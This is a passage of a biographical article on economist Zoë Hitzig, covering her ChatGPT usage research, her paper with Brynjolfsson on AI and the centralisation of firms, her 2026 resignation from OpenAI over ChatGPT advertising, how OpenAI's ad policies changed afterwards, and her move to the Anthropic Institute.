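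The main sample is a random selection of messages from people on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* puts its size at about 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million. The newsletter article *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, which suggests that OpenAI's figure counts messages rather than conversations.

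Software removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then labelled each one by following written instructions. The labels showed, for example, whether a message was for paid work and what it was about. The researchers saw only these labels, not the messages themselves. To compare users by job and education, they sent queries to an outside company that held the data, and received only totals for groups of people.

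By July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT and sending 18 billion messages every week. Work messages increased over the period of the study, but non-work messages increased faster, rising from 53 per cent to 73 per cent of the total. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. Computer programming was only 4.2 per cent of messages in June 2025. Writing was the most common use at work, at 40 per cent of work messages, and in about two-thirds of those people wanted help with existing text.

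Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression made up a small share of messages when sorted by topic. They also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49 per cent of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40 per cent, and did neither in 11 per cent. The last group, which the researchers call "expressing", includes people sharing their feelings as well as role play and other games. With 18 billion messages sent a week, it amounts to about 2 billion. This figure leaves out some personal disclosures, because describing a failing marriage to get advice counts as asking.

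A critic writing in Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* complains that the researchers tested their labels on only 149 conversations. Human readers often disagreed about the topic, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The shares for individual topics are therefore rough. The critic also notes that the study leaves out business accounts, so it understates how much people use ChatGPT for work overall, though the shift towards personal use within the consumer product is too large to dismiss as noise.

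### AI and central planning

Alongside an OpenAI project measuring what people tell a chatbot, Hitzig worked on the theoretical question of what happens when machines can gather and use what everybody knows. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), which she wrote with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, takes its title from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Hayek argued against Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought that a well-informed planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. He replied that no board could have the information it needed. One person knows about a half-empty lorry, another about some spare stock, and much of what people know is tacit knowledge, which they cannot easily write down or pass on. Even if all of it reached the centre, no single mind could process it. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should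 make the decisions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether this still holds under transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change the economy as much as the largest past technological shifts did. They use a theory of the firm in which ownership matters because contracts cannot cover everything. In this theory, people put more effort into a business if they would keep something valuable if the partnership broke down.

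In the version that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at a workshop that September, a headquarters works with one local entrepreneur, who runs a café, say. The business needs a physical asset, the café itself, and an information asset, her knowledge of the neighbourhood. The café is worth nothing without that knowledge. If the two sides bargain, each receives half the joint profit, adjusted for what each could earn alone:

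entrepreneur's share = ½ (joint profit + her profit alone − headquarters' profit alone)

Suppose learning local tastes would take her $70 worth of effort. It would raise joint profit by $100, and what she could earn from the café alone by $60. If she owns the café, she gains half of each amount, or $80 in total, so she makes the effort. If headquarters owns it, she cannot run the café alone, so she would gain only $50 and does not make the effort. Headquarters is no better placed to be the owner, because it cannot run the café without her knowledge. So she should own it, which is Hayek's conclusion.

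AI can undo this result by making her knowledge transferable. A system trained on sales records and recorded conversations may learn much of what she knows, and headquarters could then run the café without her. Ownership now strengthens headquarters' incentives, just as it did hers. Headquarters might pay $70 for a forecasting system it would not otherwise have bought. The best owner is then the side whose investment matters more.

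The full paper has two local managers and adds a benefit from coordinating them. Let λ be the factor by which central direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the fraction of that return, before any gain from coordination, that the manager could earn alone. Once knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent. Central ownership may still be better below that threshold if headquarters' own investment is important enough.

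AI also favours the centre by increasing how much information it can process. With N identical managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of 50 needs λ above about 2.4. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less freedom.

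Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to give out samples. Its co-founder said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and between 1977 and 2007 the share of American retail sales and employment in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. These cases show that information technology can shift decisions to the centre, but they long predate transformative AI, and retail chains also grew for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry most about the political consequences. Firms can turn economic power into political power, and people may invest less in their own education if machines hold the valuable knowledge.

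In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb gives three reasons why AI might lead to decentralization instead. First, headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual often spells out the local manager's job in detail. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, the café owner may no longer need the franchise. Second, AI gives individuals abilities that once required a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which people working alone with AI did as well as teams without it. Third, AI may spread quickly. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Goldfarb does not assume that decentralization would be good, since it could give more people access to dangerous tools.

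Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had anticipated some of this. They agree that knowledge can flow outwards from headquarters, but argue that the centre will keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. This argument is fair for a supermarket chain but less convincing for cafés that could operate independently. The workshop slides give the answer "Maybe" to the suggestion that AI will empower individuals as much as headquarters, and cite studies in which one AI agent did better than several working together. Those studies compared software on set tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether a large company will outperform a thousand small ones.

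Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider whether some knowledge will always be unavailable to AI, such as physical skill or experience of very rare cases. They reply in their slides that this "fights the premise of the workshop", which was about AI that can do all human cognitive work. They accept that communication delays will keep some decisions local, and that governments may require human judgement or break up large firms, but they treat such government action as a matter of politics and law. Goldfarb, discussing how fast AI will spread, objects that they give no specific reason to expect only a few firms to have it. He thinks the outcome will depend largely on competition between AI developers and the availability of open models.

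## Resignation over ChatGPT advertising and the move to Anthropic, 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, and Hitzig resigned the same day. Two days later The New York Times published her guest essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had worked on the company's safety policies and on how it built and priced its models.

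In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would try ads on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not on its more expensive plans. Sam Altman had called ads a "last resort" about two years earlier, as Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. On 4 February Anthropic pledged to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) describes the accompanying commercial as aimed directly at competitors like OpenAI. Altman called Anthropic's campaign "dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run ads as intrusive as the ones it showed.

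### The argument of the essay

Hitzig worried about the material OpenAI could use to choose ads. For years people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". In doing so they had "generated an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She argued that ads built on this archive could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and wrote that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be an important source of revenue.

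She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's stated principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". If a company shows a billion ads a day at one cent each, and could earn two cents each by dropping a limit on the data it uses, keeping that limit costs it $10 million a day. Any loss of trust from dropping the limit would come slowly and be hard to measure. The company then faces the same choice with the next limit. Mechanism designers reason about bidders in much the same way, since they don't count on good intentions when the rules reward something else.

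Hitzig cited Facebook as a precedent. It promised early users control of their data and a vote on its policies, but later abandoned those promises, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated its privacy practices. She also thought OpenAI might already be moving away from its principles, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that the company was already optimising for user engagement and had made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings.

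Facebook's history cannot establish how OpenAI will behave. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services, so it depends less on ads than Facebook does, which should weaken the incentive Hitzig describes. OpenAI's ad revenue would have to grow substantially to bring the two companies closer in this respect.

### Her three alternatives

Hitzig rejected what she called a "false choice" between shutting out people who cannot pay and exposing them to manipulation. Her first proposal was to use profits from one service or group of customers, such as businesses, to cover the cost of another. The newsletter article *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives reasons not to rely on this. Unlike its larger technology rivals, OpenAI has no other line of business to pay for its chatbot, and its premium plans had already been subsidising the free one.

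Ads brought in little per person in their first months. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber, though the average includes paying users who see no ads and people in countries where ads had not yet started. A modest rise in other income could have replaced that sum, but OpenAI has much larger ambitions. AdExchanger's *We Are Clearly in the Advertising Business Now* notes that Meta took 17 years to pass $100 billion in ad revenue, and that OpenAI has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years.

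Her second proposal was independent oversight with binding power over how the company uses people's data, "not a blog post of principles". Gizmodo is sceptical, because Meta set up an Oversight Board and then routinely ignored it. Hitzig's condition that decisions be binding is meant to prevent this, but the company could still revoke any authority it had given the board. Her proposal would probably need a law or a contract that the company could not cancel.

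The third was to put users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. The Decoder mentions Swiss cooperatives as her model. Hitzig had discussed data cooperatives with Jain and Mishkin in 2023, when the main obstacle was valuing each group's data. A cooperative that only had to decide whether OpenAI may use chats for advertising could refuse without making that calculation.

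### OpenAI's case for the ads

OpenAI set out five principles for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads should serve its mission by making AI more widely available, and they should not affect ChatGPT's answers. Conversations should stay private from advertisers, users should control how OpenAI uses their data, and the company should put trust ahead of revenue. In his reply to Anthropic, Altman also argued that ads let OpenAI offer better AI to people who cannot afford a subscription. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

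OpenAI promised only to keep people's conversations from advertisers, which is narrower than the firewall between conversations and ads that Gizmodo described. When the tests began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the company would choose ads using the topic of the current chat, past chats and past reactions to ads. A user who asks about recipes might therefore see an ad for meal kits, and the advertiser would learn only how many people viewed or clicked it. The promise does not meet Hitzig's objection, because OpenAI can use its archive of conversations to influence people without sharing it.

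In the usage study Hitzig co-wrote, self-expression made up only a small share of messages, so the archive may contain less confession than she implies. But a small share of billions is still many messages, and SiliconANGLE cites a figure of a million people a week who talk to ChatGPT about mental distress. OpenAI's stronger answer is that it keeps ads out of such conversations. Whether that is enough depends on how long the exclusion lasts, and Hitzig doubted that it would last.

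Users seem fairly relaxed about the ads. In a survey by the research firm Forrester, cited by Gizmodo, 83 per cent of people said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads. In March OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. These findings support the view that ads are acceptable in exchange for free access. But they also suggest that OpenAI would lose few users if it went a little further with advertising, so they do little to reassure anyone who accepts Hitzig's argument about incentives.

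### How the ads changed by December 2026

At the launch, OpenAI barred ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies*, the company stopped automatically blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice in April. In Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson said that ads might follow a general question about exercise, diet or budgeting, but that sensitive conversations remained off limits. OpenAI also added personal health conversations to its list of sensitive ones. Under these rules, a question about a parent's serious illness should not attract an ad.

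In July SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, found ads on 28.69 per cent of the commercial healthcare prompts it tested in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* cautions that these were commercial queries rather than personal health conversations, so the figure is not evidence that OpenAI broke its rules. The article also notes that OpenAI had updated its February announcement three times but left in an old sentence about regulated topics that misdescribed the policy.

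By November, OpenAI had also begun to allow approved American companies to advertise health insurance, medical tests, mortgages and personal loans, and licensed lawyers to advertise their services. It still banned political ads and ads for debt settlement.

The February announcement promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". By August advertisers could use "custom audiences", lists of people they want to reach. The news site 404 Media tested the system in October by running its own ads, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises the results. An advertiser uploads email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising codes, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. OpenAI replied that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and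 that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. The minimum stops an advertiser from singling out one person, but does not by itself prevent lists of people who share a private trait.

Payment also began to count for more in the choice of ads. In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers were competing, it would show the most relevant ad first. By October it was weighing relevance together with advertisers' bids, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Ads had originally appeared only below answers, but OpenAI now tested them on the screen while ChatGPT generates a picture. In September it had started testing "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as chatbots that a business sponsors and that people can talk to after clicking an ad. This was not a reversal, since OpenAI had suggested in January that users would soon be able to question an ad directly.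 But it does bring businesses into conversations, where Hitzig thought people were most open.

Meanwhile, ChatGPT advertising expanded quickly. In October, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and reports 20,000 advertisers in late August.

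Regulators and users have challenged OpenAI's handling of data. By June, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating its advertising, user data and safety practices, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August the company asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". This argument does not contradict the promise about ads, because third parties need not be advertisers, but it shows how broadly the terms allow OpenAI to share prompts.

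So far these changes partly support Hitzig's prediction that later ads would not follow OpenAI's principles. The five principles remain in force unchanged, and OpenAI still labels its ads, says they have no influence on answers, keeps conversations from advertisers and excludes sensitive chats from advertising. But it relaxed its more specific rule on regulated topics within three months, and most of its later changes gave advertisers more topics, more kinds of targeting or more places to appear. OpenAI revised its ad policies seven times between March and November, which supports her complaint that a company can rewrite principles it has only published. However, it had said from the start that it would expand the programme as its safeguards improved, and a cautious trial that went well might have developed similarly. ChatGPT had also carried ads for only ten months, while Facebook took years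 to drop its promises.

### The Anthropic Institute and Johns Hopkins

Hitzig next joined Anthropic, which launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the institute, which combines the company's teams for testing dangerous capabilities, studying how people use AI and tracking its economic effects. Anthropic named Hitzig as one of three founding hires and said she would "connect our economics work to model training and development". The other two were Matt Botvinick, who works on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek.

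The announcement includes no comment from Hitzig on why she joined. Anthropic was promoting Claude on the same difference she had written about, so hiring her helped its case against OpenAI. Her move does not weaken the essay's argument, which readers can check against OpenAI's later actions. She had not objected to working for an AI company as such.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic grants that advertising helps people discover products and allows services such as email to be free, but says that Claude should act "unambiguously in our users' interests" and will remain ad-free. Claude still had no ads on 6 December 2026, according to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026). By the standard Hitzig set for OpenAI, however, this pledge is also just a blog post of principles. Anthropic has less reason to break it while it earns nothing from ads in Claude, but Altman's change of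 mind shows that a company can turn to advertising when it needs money.

The institute faces a similar question about its independence. Ekpotu thinks the institute's value will depend on whether its findings can change what Anthropic does. In its research agenda of 7 May, Anthropic (2026) said that the institute would shape the company's decisions and increasingly inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is charged with keeping Anthropic focused on humanity's long-term benefit.

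Several questions in that agenda are close to Hitzig's earlier research, although Anthropic does not say who wrote them. One is whether firms that can centralise knowledge more easily will grow larger and have more reason to watch their workers, a central concern of her paper with Brynjolfsson. Another is when AI agents that negotiate for people make markets fairer or more efficient. A third, which connects economics with training most directly, is whether developers can change how models perform to correct underinvestment in fields such as drug discovery and materials science. These fields get less investment than their benefit to society would justify because markets steer improvements in AI towards whatever earns the developer most. This underinvestment is a version of the public goods problem that quadratic funding addresses.

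Hitzig was due to give a talk at Harvard, "AI and the Concentration of Power", on 14 April, about a month after the institute's launch. In its listing, the Berkman Klein Center described her as a scholar of the political economy of AI and mentioned her essay on leaving OpenAI.

Her fellowship at Harvard ended in 2026, and she will next become an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy in Washington. According to the school's profile, she currently works at the Anthropic Institute and studies how to design markets and digital infrastructure that protect privacy, support democratic government and spread the benefits of technology widely. The profile lists three papers, on private auctions, the use of ChatGPT and central planning, all from before she joined Anthropic.
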